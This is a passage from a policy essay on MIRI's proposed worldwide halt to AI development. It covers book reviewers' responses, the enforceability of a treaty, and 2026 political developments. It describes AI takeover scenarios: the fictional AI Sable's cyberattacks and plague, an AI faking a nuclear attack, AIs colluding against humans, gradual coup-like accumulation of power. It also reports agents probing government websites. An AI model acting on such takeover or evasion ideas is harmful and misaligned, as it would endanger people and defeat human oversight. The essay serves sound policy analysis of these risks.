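If governments decided that this was too great a sacrifice and let research continue, the restrictions would shift to ordinary computers. At a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years to offer the same protection, and to a desktop card a third as powerful a year after that. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to think this would take longer. For runs of around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP,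 they estimate that a decade of better methods brought a total gain of perhaps 20 times, less than better chips brought over the same period. Home computers can manage much larger runs than that, but they may still benefit less from new methods than datacenters do.

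## What reviewers of the book said about the halt

Most reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concentrate on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. A review's bearing on MIRI's policy depends on how it answers two narrower questions: whether people get only one attempt at alignment, and whether governments should respond with a halt. Several reviewers answered these two questions differently.

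Some reviewers had followed AI risk for years. Scott Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, shortly before it came out, and Mowshowitz reviewed it on his own blog the week it was published. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, posted a short review on Twitter. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), using the initials of the book's title. Clara Collier reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* (2025) for Asterisk, the magazine she edits.

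*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (2025) is by a reviewer with a background in social science and national security who had not thought much about AI risk. A blogger called Nomads Vagabonds objected mainly to the policy, according to Mowshowitz's collection of responses, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

| Reviewer | Outlet | Date | Only one attempt? | A halt now? | Main reason |
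|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | September 2025 | Partly | No, but it fits the authors' assumptions | Expects time to study dangerous AIs before deciding |
| Mowshowitz | Own blog | 19 September 2025 | Yes, in effect | Not yet | Thinks smaller steps can still help |
| MacAskill | Twitter | September 2025 | Thinks it matters much less if progress is gradual | No | Prefers many smaller measures |
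| Collier | Asterisk | September 2025 | No, if progress is continuous | No | Thinks the chip limits assume a sudden leap |
| Shlegeris | Effective Altruism Forum | September 2025 | No clear answer | No | Accepts much of the danger but finds the recommendations poor |
| Nomads Vagabonds | Own blog | September 2025 | No clear answer | No | Thinks the demands are politically unreasonable |
| Semi-outsider | LessWrong | Autumn 2025 | No | Doubts that a treaty could achieve it | Thinks a treaty is too weak for the threat |
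| Kraus | Lawfare | 5 December 2025 | Unsettled | Takes no position | Thinks the argument depends on three open questions |

Collier rejects the halt largely because she rejects the premise behind it. Shlegeris and Nomads Vagabonds accept much of what the book says about the danger but not its remedy. Mowshowitz, who is less certain of extinction than Yudkowsky and Soares, wants governments to prepare for a halt without imposing one yet. Of the eight reviewers, only Alexander, Mowshowitz, Nomads Vagabonds and the semi-outsider discuss the policy at any length. Reviewers who favour the book therefore seldom endorse its treaty.

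### Whether gradual progress gives people more attempts

According to Collier, most people working on AI safety expect future AIs to be similar enough to current ones that today's research will be useful. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there will be only one attempt depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from below human ability to far above it. She expects people to get more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She complains that the book has only two sentences on fast takeoff and does not defend it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but she points out that it has already been between the two for quite a while.

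Collier also connects this dispute to the limit of eight GPUs, which she traces to the beliefs that the danger will come from one superintelligent AI, that other systems could not monitor or counter it, and that it could improve its own code until it hardly needed more hardware. But MIRI's uncertainty about how much computing power a superintelligence needs would be a reason for a low limit even if many AIs improved gradually.

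Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), where he says present alignment research is relevant but insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that people get only one attempt to deflect it. Everything they have learned from earlier spacecraft is relevant, but they could not try again after a failure, which would be global, lethal and irreversible. Similarly, people would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

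Collier conceded in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had made the assumed takeoff sound too extreme. She still thought the book's story made sense only if the first AI with general human abilities differed radically from the systems before it.

Harms counts attempts at the case where failure kills everyone, and there is only one of those however slowly AI improves. The chances to learn beforehand, which Collier counts, affect how likely that attempt is to succeed. For example, if the chance of failure started at 90 per cent and the lessons from each new generation of AI removed a tenth of whatever chance remained, it would be about 11 per cent after 20 generations (0.9 × 0.9<sup>20</sup>). Yudkowsky and Soares would expect much less improvement, because they think many of the lessons will fail once an AI can take over. Collier's objection therefore weakens the forecast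 of near-certain extinction more than it weakens the no-retries claim.

Collier also writes that most mainstream AI safety organisations think policies like the chip limit would "tank the global economy". Harms questions how, arguing that the limit would affect few people directly and that businesses could go on using existing AI. People would miss out on wealth that better AI might have brought, but they would not become poorer than they are now. This answers the charge for most households, but it overlooks investors who have paid for datacentres expecting better models. Collier does not explain how their losses would ruin the whole economy.

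### Whether a misaligned AI would win

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. On the first, he is wary of the book's comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, since superintelligence has no clear precedent. He also finds it hard to rule out that near-future AIs will be capable enough to help with alignment research and still safe enough to use.

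The no-retries claim depends on who would win a conflict with a misaligned AI, because people who defeated it could try again. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could protect their models' weights better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check an AI's messages for signs of malice. By the time a superintelligence appeared, there might also be billions of other capable AIs to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side, so they might cooperate with each other. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent such cooperation.

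Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of present AI methods, also doubted that the AI would inevitably win. He thought people might survive its first attack and fight back. Mowshowitz thought this was wrong, but added that even a large chance of the AI winning, rather than a certainty, would be reason enough not to build it. A smaller chance would be more open to argument, since people would have to weigh it against the benefits.

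Kraus finds the book's fictional story implausible in its account of the period before superintelligence. An AI called Sable carries out advanced cyberattacks and starts a plague that lasts for years, yet nobody suspects an AI. Kraus expects job losses, scams, autonomous weapons or acts of bioterrorism to alarm the public well before that, and thinks governments might respond. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", but Kraus thinks defending that claim would need its own book. If he is right about public alarm, extinction is less likely, and governments may also become more willing to sign a treaty. He mentions the treaty only briefly. He thinks less drastic measures could also be valuable, especially if alignment turns out fairly easy, but he considers even a small chance of extinction arguably too high.

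### MacAskill's many smaller measures

MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He expected people to use each generation of AI to help align the next, as Kraus also suggested. Each step would give them a great deal of AI labour and a better idea of what the first superintelligence would be like. He called it "misguided" to think that a gradual rise in ability has little value just because people must still prevent a takeover on the first try.

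He objected that the ban itself was extremely unlikely to happen, distracted people from more practical work, and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. For example, stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up, so there would be more competitors if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He suggested that governments could instead ban certain kinds of AI, such as systems trained to carry out long tasks by themselves.

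In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2025) rejects the idea that a gradual rise in AI capabilities removes the problem. He compares it to saying that a general can never stage a coup because he receives only one new soldier a day. The general's good behaviour while he is weak proves little, as with Bob, the mock dictator in the supplement. Bensinger also doubts that AIs could supply the missing alignment research. He expects them to be as stumped as people are, make confident mistakes, produce nothing useful, or work against the researchers.

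He also asks supporters of this plan what would show them that it was failing, how early they would find out, and whether governments would still have time to stop. He thinks a proposal's unpopularity is a weak reason to reject it, since people who refuse to discuss an unpopular idea help keep it unpopular. Someone who would support a halt under certain conditions can say so publicly and let others judge whether the conditions hold.

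Bensinger took MacAskill to be telling governments to sit back and let companies race. Shlegeris and others told Bensinger that he had misread MacAskill, and MacAskill later confirmed this. MacAskill said he valued the option to slow AI down in future, supported government monitoring of computing power, and thought the current situation was crazy. He gave a range of 1 to 40 per cent for the risk of an AI takeover, and had put his own estimate at 1 to 10 per cent. He proposed trying everything that helps a little, including ways to slow the period when AIs take over AI research. His best guess was that this period would bring three to five years of progress in one year.

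He was unsure whether to slow AI at present and leaned slightly towards speeding it up, because automated AI research would then begin while computing power was scarcer, which would limit how far AI could advance through better software alone. He also thought society would notice the danger earlier. MIRI's advice for the present is the opposite, although both he and MIRI want to slow the later, more dangerous stage.

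MacAskill mainly asked how anyone could be confident that alignment work would fall short, even with help from advanced AI, and that only a worldwide moratorium would therefore make a real difference. A reader responded by asking how anyone could be confident that the work would be enough. If failure cannot be corrected, the reader's question seems more important for deciding whether to build a superintelligence. MacAskill's question matters for deciding what to do in the meantime, because someone who thinks smaller measures achieve nothing will not spend time or money on them.

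MacAskill also said he knew nobody who both put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and thought that only a worldwide moratorium could reduce it. Scher and colleagues come close to that position in the November agreement, arguing that a risk of around 10 per cent would be enough to justify a halt. MacAskill did not name a sign that would tell him his plan was failing. The monitoring he supports would still help governments to act if one appeared, which is the purpose of MIRI's off switch.

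### Alexander on a remedy that fits its assumptions

Alexander puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent and guesses that MIRI puts it at 95 to 99. He thinks the response Yudkowsky and Soares propose is on the right scale if they are right about the danger. Inspections, limits on chips and, in the worst case, military strikes are more or less what governments already use to control nuclear weapons.

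Alexander prefers to work in small steps by keeping AI companies honest, helping the more responsible ones stay in the race, and paying for research into what AIs are trying to do. People could then decide on stronger measures once dangerous AI was close enough to understand. This works only if people can see the danger while they can still act, and in the book's story about Sable, they have little time. Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on all its developer's GPUs, because a new technique makes it much smarter when it has more of them. Alexander objects that this technique conveniently turns a gradual process into one where a single AI suddenly becomes a threat. He expects many competing AIs to improve over several years.

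Bensinger's reply to MacAskill also covers this complaint. Bensinger says the 16-hour run was based on o3, an OpenAI model that had just taken ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. He thinks AI regularly advances in steps of that size, and that these add up to a fairly smooth curve. Sable also stays near human level at first and does not improve itself explosively. This defends the story's realism well, but it does not show that developers would miss every warning, and Alexander's strategy depends on their noticing some.

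Alexander also considers why a 5 or 10 per cent chance of disaster so rarely persuades people to change everything. Campaigners make similar claims about falling sperm counts, low birth rates and dying insects. People who cannot check each claim usually wait for better evidence, which often serves them well. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led to the forced sterilisation of millions, and the predicted disaster never came. But the same habit left the United States unprepared for Covid.

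Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than most such dangers, partly because people would have to prevent a superintelligence from doing harm rather than react afterwards. The no-retries claim is therefore also a reason to act on weaker evidence than people would normally demand, because waiting for conclusive evidence could mean waiting for the catastrophe itself. The claim does not establish how much weaker the evidence can be, and he relies on practical judgement to decide.

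He wished the book had spent less time on controlling GPUs. He never doubted that the major countries could run such a system if they all agreed on it, but he wanted to know how they would come to agree. The answer he found was that leaders should say they are open to a treaty, while everyone else spreads the word, protests and votes. He thought this might not be hopeless, because more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI opposed it.

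### A treaty too weak for the threat

Before reading the book, the semi-outsider reviewer thought the danger of extinction was far-fetched and suspected AI executives of using it to advertise their products. The book left the reviewer unsure, partly because its proposal would cost technology companies money. But the reviewer thought the proposal was far too weak, and compared it to warning that drug cartels were about to start a war in the street and then asking the homeowners' association to pass a resolution against violence.

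The reviewer gave two historical examples. The Kellogg-Briand Pact outlawed war in the late 1920s but did not prevent it. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United Nations commission would have supervised all nuclear projects, and the United States would then have destroyed its atomic weapons. That plan failed, in conditions the reviewer considers much more favourable than those facing an AI treaty.

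In the discussion that followed, a reader asked what would work better. The reviewer had no good answer, but thought a response on the scale of the threat might mean a world government, or forcing everyone who knew how to build AI into seclusion and hunting down anyone who refused, accepting a nuclear war with China if necessary. The reviewer added that a cleverer solution would probably have to make AI unprofitable. Another reader replied that a ban enforced by a few great powers would take far less effort than a world government.

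The comparison with a homeowners' association fits a simple declaration better than it fits the draft treaty, which provides for inspections and military attacks. Those measures would make the treaty harder to break, but they would not persuade a reluctant government to sign it.

Like Kraus, the reviewer doubted the sharp division between Before and After, and expected a period in between when an AI might try to kill everyone and fail. For example, an AI with exceptional hacking skills might try to start a nuclear war by faking an attack on radar screens, and might or might not succeed. The reviewer thought entering this period could be a reasonable risk if the benefits of AI were large enough.

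Even if survivors could learn from such an attack, any attack might succeed. If five AIs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. To benefit from the warning, people would have to stop after the first attack or make the next one much less likely to work. The reviewer accepts that they might instead make a superficial fix and carry on.

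### Asking for more than politicians will consider

The blogger Nomads Vagabonds took a more practical line than the semi-outsider. In Mowshowitz's account, Nomads Vagabonds largely accepted the book's first two parts but argued that people who expect a catastrophe should compromise and ask for measures politicians might grant, since even a 1 per cent reduction in the risk would be worth having. Mowshowitz replies that this depends on how much the smaller measures achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares think they achieve very little, so they prefer a small chance of a halt.

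Suppose smaller measures would remove a share *s* of the risk, a halt would remove a share *e*, and a campaign for a halt would raise the chance of getting one by *h*. Someone who had to choose between the smaller measures and the campaign should campaign if *h* × *e* is greater than *s*. If *h* is 0.01 and *e* is 0.9, the campaign is better only if the smaller measures would remove less than 0.9 per cent of the risk. The size of the risk multiplies both sides, so it does not affect the comparison. Two people who both put the risk at 50 per cent could therefore still disagree about whether to campaign for a halt.

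Mowshowitz thinks it is sensible for different groups to pursue both. He notes that campaigners have sometimes changed society by demanding what seemed impossible, for good causes such as abolishing slavery and for very bad ones. But a large demand can make smaller ones harder to win. MacAskill describes talking to a potential donor who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor thought that AI safety meant stopping AI, considered this a dumb idea that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big reason. One conversation is weak evidence about donors in general, but it is a concrete example of the harm that Duleba's critics had warned about.

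Mowshowitz does not endorse a ban now, but he wants governments to start building the means to agree on one and enforce it. He is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone, and he inserted "probably" into the book's title for his first collection of responses, *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies* (2025). He thinks AI is improving fast enough to leave people effectively one attempt at making it safe, though with many warnings beforehand. He writes that even if the risk were 10 to 20 per cent, as a blogger called Nostream estimated, he would favour not building superintelligence for a while, if that were possible.

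The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen recommended the book, though he saw significant holes in its central argument. His main objection was that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilising and might be fatal, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. He said he had no good solution to this problem.

Shlegeris called the last part of the book "pretty bad" and suggested skipping it, although he thought the first two parts explained the basic danger better than anything else available to general readers. In his exchange with Bensinger, he said that claims much weaker than near-certain extinction mattered most for decisions. He thought the book emphasised a stronger claim that it failed to justify. Bensinger answered that critics who agreed with MIRI on those weaker claims should say so more loudly. He cared far more about agreement that governments might need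 to slow or halt AI than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or higher.

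## Whether states would agree to a halt and could enforce it

Someone who accepts MIRI's whole account of the danger may still doubt that governments could carry out a halt. The United States and China would both have to want one. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and together they would have to stop everyone else. MIRI and its critics both draw evidence from the history of nuclear weapons.

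### The nuclear record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2025 there were nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to build any. In return, the five promised to help with nuclear energy and to work towards disarmament. International inspectors check reactors and fuel, exporting countries restrict sales of nuclear technology, and the great powers pressure governments that seem to want a bomb. About a dozen countries seriously pursued nuclear weapons and then gave up.

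Yudkowsky and Soares find this record encouraging. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they point out that the world has gone more than eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war, although many experts expected one. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. They write that another eighty years before anyone builds a superintelligence might well be enough.

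However, the absence of nuclear war shows only that countries with nuclear weapons have refrained from using them, whereas an AI treaty would have to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. The nuclear treaty has been less successful at preventing countries from building weapons, since four countries outside it now have them. Other countries can tolerate this because they can deter a nuclear attack.

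With no retries, the same success rate would be far too low. Suppose an AI treaty stopped three-quarters of serious attempts, which is roughly the nuclear record if twelve countries gave up and four did not. If there were 16 independent attempts, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.75<sup>16</sup>, or about 1 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 16, the treaty would need a 99.3 per cent chance of stopping each one. The requirement might be lower, since a secret AI project could fail even if nobody stopped it.

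### What the two governments would gain or lose

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments would have no reason to cheat if they understood the danger. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. If the leaders of the United States and China believed that superintelligence would kill them and their children, they would want a ban and would help enforce it.

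Much depends on how likely governments think extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a government might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance of extinction, *G* the value it places on success and *L* the loss it would suffer from extinction. If its rival has stopped, cheating looks worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. At a *p* of 0.95, *G* would have to be more than 19 times *L*, but at 0.1 it would only have to be more than a ninth of *L*.

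This is a problem for the November agreement, which argues that a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify a halt. It is easier to persuade a government to sign if it only has to accept a 10 per cent risk, but a government that thinks the risk is no higher than that still has a motive to cheat. It also has more reason to race if it thinks a rival is cheating, because it may prefer taking the risk itself to letting the rival win. A government that was nearly certain of extinction would gain nothing by racing.

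One critic of the plan, writing shortly before the book came out, argued that the nuclear treaty worked because it did not ask the great powers to give up anything important. They already had nuclear weapons, wanted to keep others from getting them, and never kept their promise to disarm. A halt would require the two leading countries to stop their own most valuable projects. Someone who replied pointed out that each great power would still prefer everyone else to obey the ban. That gives both countries a reason to sign, but not to comply when they think they can avoid detection.

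The critic also thought that strict limits make cheating more rewarding. If two countries agree to keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, the balance between them changes little. If they agree to have none and one secretly builds 800, it may be able to dominate the other. A country that secretly built a controllable superintelligence would have a similar advantage. MIRI replies that nobody could control a superintelligence, but this answers the objection only for governments that MIRI has persuaded.

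Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in having almost no commercial use, so few companies would lose money from a ban. AI companies and their investors expect to become very rich, and they can lobby against a halt in their own countries before anyone has to persuade a foreign government. The critic compared AI to illegal drugs, which smugglers get even into prisons because people will pay for them. The reply was that a company could not openly sell the services of an illegal AI, so the AI would be much less profitable. That should deter ordinary businesses, but not a government that wanted the AI for military purposes or expected to be too powerful to punish once it had succeeded.

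### Checking each other and stopping everyone else

A halt would in some ways be easier to enforce than nuclear arms control. Advanced AI chips are scarce and come from a few factories, and a datacenter large enough for frontier training is harder to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors could therefore track chips much as they track nuclear fuel.

The same chip can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model, whereas highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Someone can also copy a trained model in minutes, while each new bomb needs its own fissile material. Nuclear inspectors know what goes into a bomb, but nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence. Governments can still set a legal limit without knowing the true threshold, as both of MIRI's texts do, but they may set it too high.

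Inspecting datacenters would also expose more secrets than inspecting civilian reactors, which reveal little about a country's defences. The critic asked what would happen if Chinese inspectors arrived at the Utah datacenter of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. The United States would be unlikely to let them in, and China would be unlikely to accept an assurance that the computers were used only to spy on China. Inspectors in Iraq were too deferential in the 1980s and missed a secret nuclear programme. In the 1990s they demanded so much access that Saddam Hussein refused, even though he no longer had an active programme.

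MIRI's proposed verification methods are meant to reduce this conflict by showing what kind of calculation is running without revealing its content. The reply to the critic suggested neutral inspectors and cryptographic proofs for the same purpose. If such methods work, the two governments could check declared datacenters without revealing much. They would still have to rely on intelligence to find a datacenter in a bunker on a military base, and their spies have much less practice at finding secret AI training than at finding nuclear sites, which they have done for decades.

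The two countries would probably find it easier to restrain others than to trust each other. Most countries could not make their own advanced chips, and pressure from great powers kept most weaker states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all warning that they would treat an attempt at superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who thought they were wrong would probably not want to defy them. As a last resort, they could use the kind of force that Article XII of the draft treaty permits.

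North Korea shows that a determined government can hold out against such pressure. Governments would also have to watch more groups than they do for nuclear weapons, which only a state could try to build, because a company with a few hundred good engineers and a datacenter might try to develop banned AI. It helps that most of those engineers probably wouldn't want to move to a lawless country to continue. But as chips and algorithms improve, more people will be able to try, and pressure on governments will do less to prevent it.

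### The value of a halt that leaks

The person who answered the critic accepted that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than nuclear treaties and might not last, but argued that it only had to buy time. On this view, people should compare an imperfectly enforced halt with no halt, rather than with a perfectly enforced one.

If a halt had a 5 per cent chance each year of failing in a way that leads to a superintelligence, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Those are large gains for someone who expects superintelligence within ten years without a halt. But if alignment takes thirty years, as Yudkowsky suggested in TIME, the halt would have about a four in five chance of failing first.

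A breach of the ban could also make the first critical try more dangerous. Careful developers are more likely to obey a ban, so the people who break it may be the most reckless, and they would have to work in secret without outside advice. This risk matters a great deal to anyone who thinks a careful company might succeed, but little to MIRI, which expects careful companies to fail as well. MIRI can support a treaty that it expects to fail eventually because it thinks almost any delay is worth having if researchers use it.

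### What the AI companies did in 2026

Some of the political support that MIRI lacked in 2023 appeared in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he outlined legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed that independent testers examine new models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

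Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries must not build it first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The delays from his waiting period would add up to thirty years only after developers had built more than 120 successive generations of AI.

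Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had gone further by pausing training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is worried, which many people had doubted. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and neither pause required competitors to stop.

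On 29 September, Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who called for "self-policing". WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. It doesn't limit the size of training runs or give anyone the power to stop a dangerous project, even if an auditor notices one.

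### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound much closer to MIRI's subject than they are. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

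An incident channel resembles one part of the second stage of MIRI's November plan, but the two governments have promised only to report serious incidents after they happen, not to give warning of large training runs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what relations between the two countries allowed. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

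The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in none of the written statements from the meeting. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement would also leave both countries free to train any AI they liked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research organisation, expected AI mistakes in war to keep killing people until a catastrophic one made everyone reconsider. MIRI is instead concerned about a danger that would leave no survivors to learn from it.

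The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change but reported that Trump gave no details or date. In September he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and rejected any international regulation that would control or stifle it. Xi asked for AI to remain under human control at all times (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Keeping AI under human control would rule out a superintelligence only if Xi believed nobody could control one.

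So neither president has publicly accepted the belief on which Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about incentives depends. Bessent said American policy was to keep a technological lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign datacenters, and Beijing objected.

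Such restrictions could help a future halt, because officials who enforce them learn how to track chips. They could also undermine one if they push China to make its own chips. Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China was ordering few of the American chips it could legally buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the two governments will have to monitor a second supply chain, and the United States will no longer be able to cut off China's chip supply by itself.

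### A bill in Congress

The American proposal closest to a halt is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

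The bill's ban on superintelligence is stricter than MIRI's proposal because it has no end date, while MIRI wants people to build superintelligence once they know how to do so safely. The bill is weaker in other ways. Its pause on advanced AI could end as soon as the agency was ready, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. After that, the ban would depend on recognising a superintelligence by its abilities, including the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's treaty limits training compute to avoid relying on such a test. The law also could not stop other countries until they signed an agreement.

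The bill's chances improved in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* reports that Sanders will reintroduce it in January 2027. In one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters said AI and datacenters had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict datacenters. Much of the opposition to datacenters concerns noise, pollution and electricity, so it is unclear how many of these voters would support a worldwide halt. Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

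Even a sympathetic government would need time to negotiate. An analyst who compared earlier international agreements in 2023 guessed that the United States and China would take about four years to sign one limiting AI training, with a likely range of two to eight. The estimate assumed that the public and political leaders were already alarmed enough to make extreme measures possible. Even then, with campaigners pushing hard, the analyst put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40 per cent. If such alarm arrived at the start of 2027, the central estimate would put a signed agreement in 2031, a year before the median date MIRI's researchers had expected for AGI.

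## What a halt would be for and when it could end

A halt would postpone the only attempt people get at aligning a superintelligence. People alive during the halt would gain those years, but the attempt would be no safer unless somebody used the time to improve its chances of success. Supporters of a halt therefore need to explain what people would do with the time and how they would know when they had done enough.

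### Making researchers smarter

MIRI wants alignment researchers to be able to work without a deadline, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that time alone would be enough. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, they write that alignment does not look unsolvable, but that researchers who think they have solved it cannot yet reliably judge whether they have. They compare them to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to make gold. Scientists often abandon a wrong theory only after repeated failures, which superintelligence would not allow.

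Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology can make some researchers much more intelligent. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. People somewhat more intelligent than him might notice their own mistakes so reliably that a design would work whenever they expected it to. Yudkowsky and Soares think modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human emotions and motives, and so would be far less dangerous than an AI with an unfamiliar mind. MIRI has also suggested whole-brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain on a computer.

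In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) defends human intelligence amplification (HIA) on the grounds that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. That is a reason to expect enhancement to help, but not to expect it to help enough. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that restricting enhancement to chosen people looks largely infeasible and ethically fraught. If everyone has access, cleverer people will be trying to evade the halt as well as working on alignment.

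Enhancement could also take a long time. Suppose the first genetically enhanced children were born ten years into a halt, began research at 25, and needed 15 years to solve alignment. The halt would have to last 50 years. If it had a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting that long would be only about 8 per cent. A treatment for adults would be quicker, if anyone could develop one. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and recommend it as one option among several. They add that people who dislike enhancement can still support a halt.

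### Deciding when to resume

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a halt could last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. They guess that a permanent halt would require draconian control over people's thoughts and activities. Like Duleba, they do not want a permanent halt. They hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

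MIRI describes the conditions for resuming only in general terms. In 2024 it wanted a halt until people had "justified confidence" that they understood AI systems. Scher and colleagues want a halt until development can go ahead without risks such as extinction, war and misuse. Officials would still need a way to tell when people had reached that point, and MIRI conceded that regulators might find this difficult.

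The no-retries claim itself makes it hard to decide when a halt could end. Regulators usually approve a new aircraft or medicine after trials, but MIRI holds that good behaviour in a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. A regulator would therefore have to approve a theory of alignment before anyone could test it on a strong AI. If the regulator asked the researchers for advice, it would be relying on the people whose overconfidence worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

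MIRI suggested enhancement and emulation partly because the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. For example, officials could ask enhanced researchers to predict the results of 100 difficult engineering projects. If they got every one right, the researchers' confidence in an alignment method would deserve more weight. But researchers who were wrong 3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 100 right. Success on ordinary projects might also be a poor guide to success with a superintelligence.

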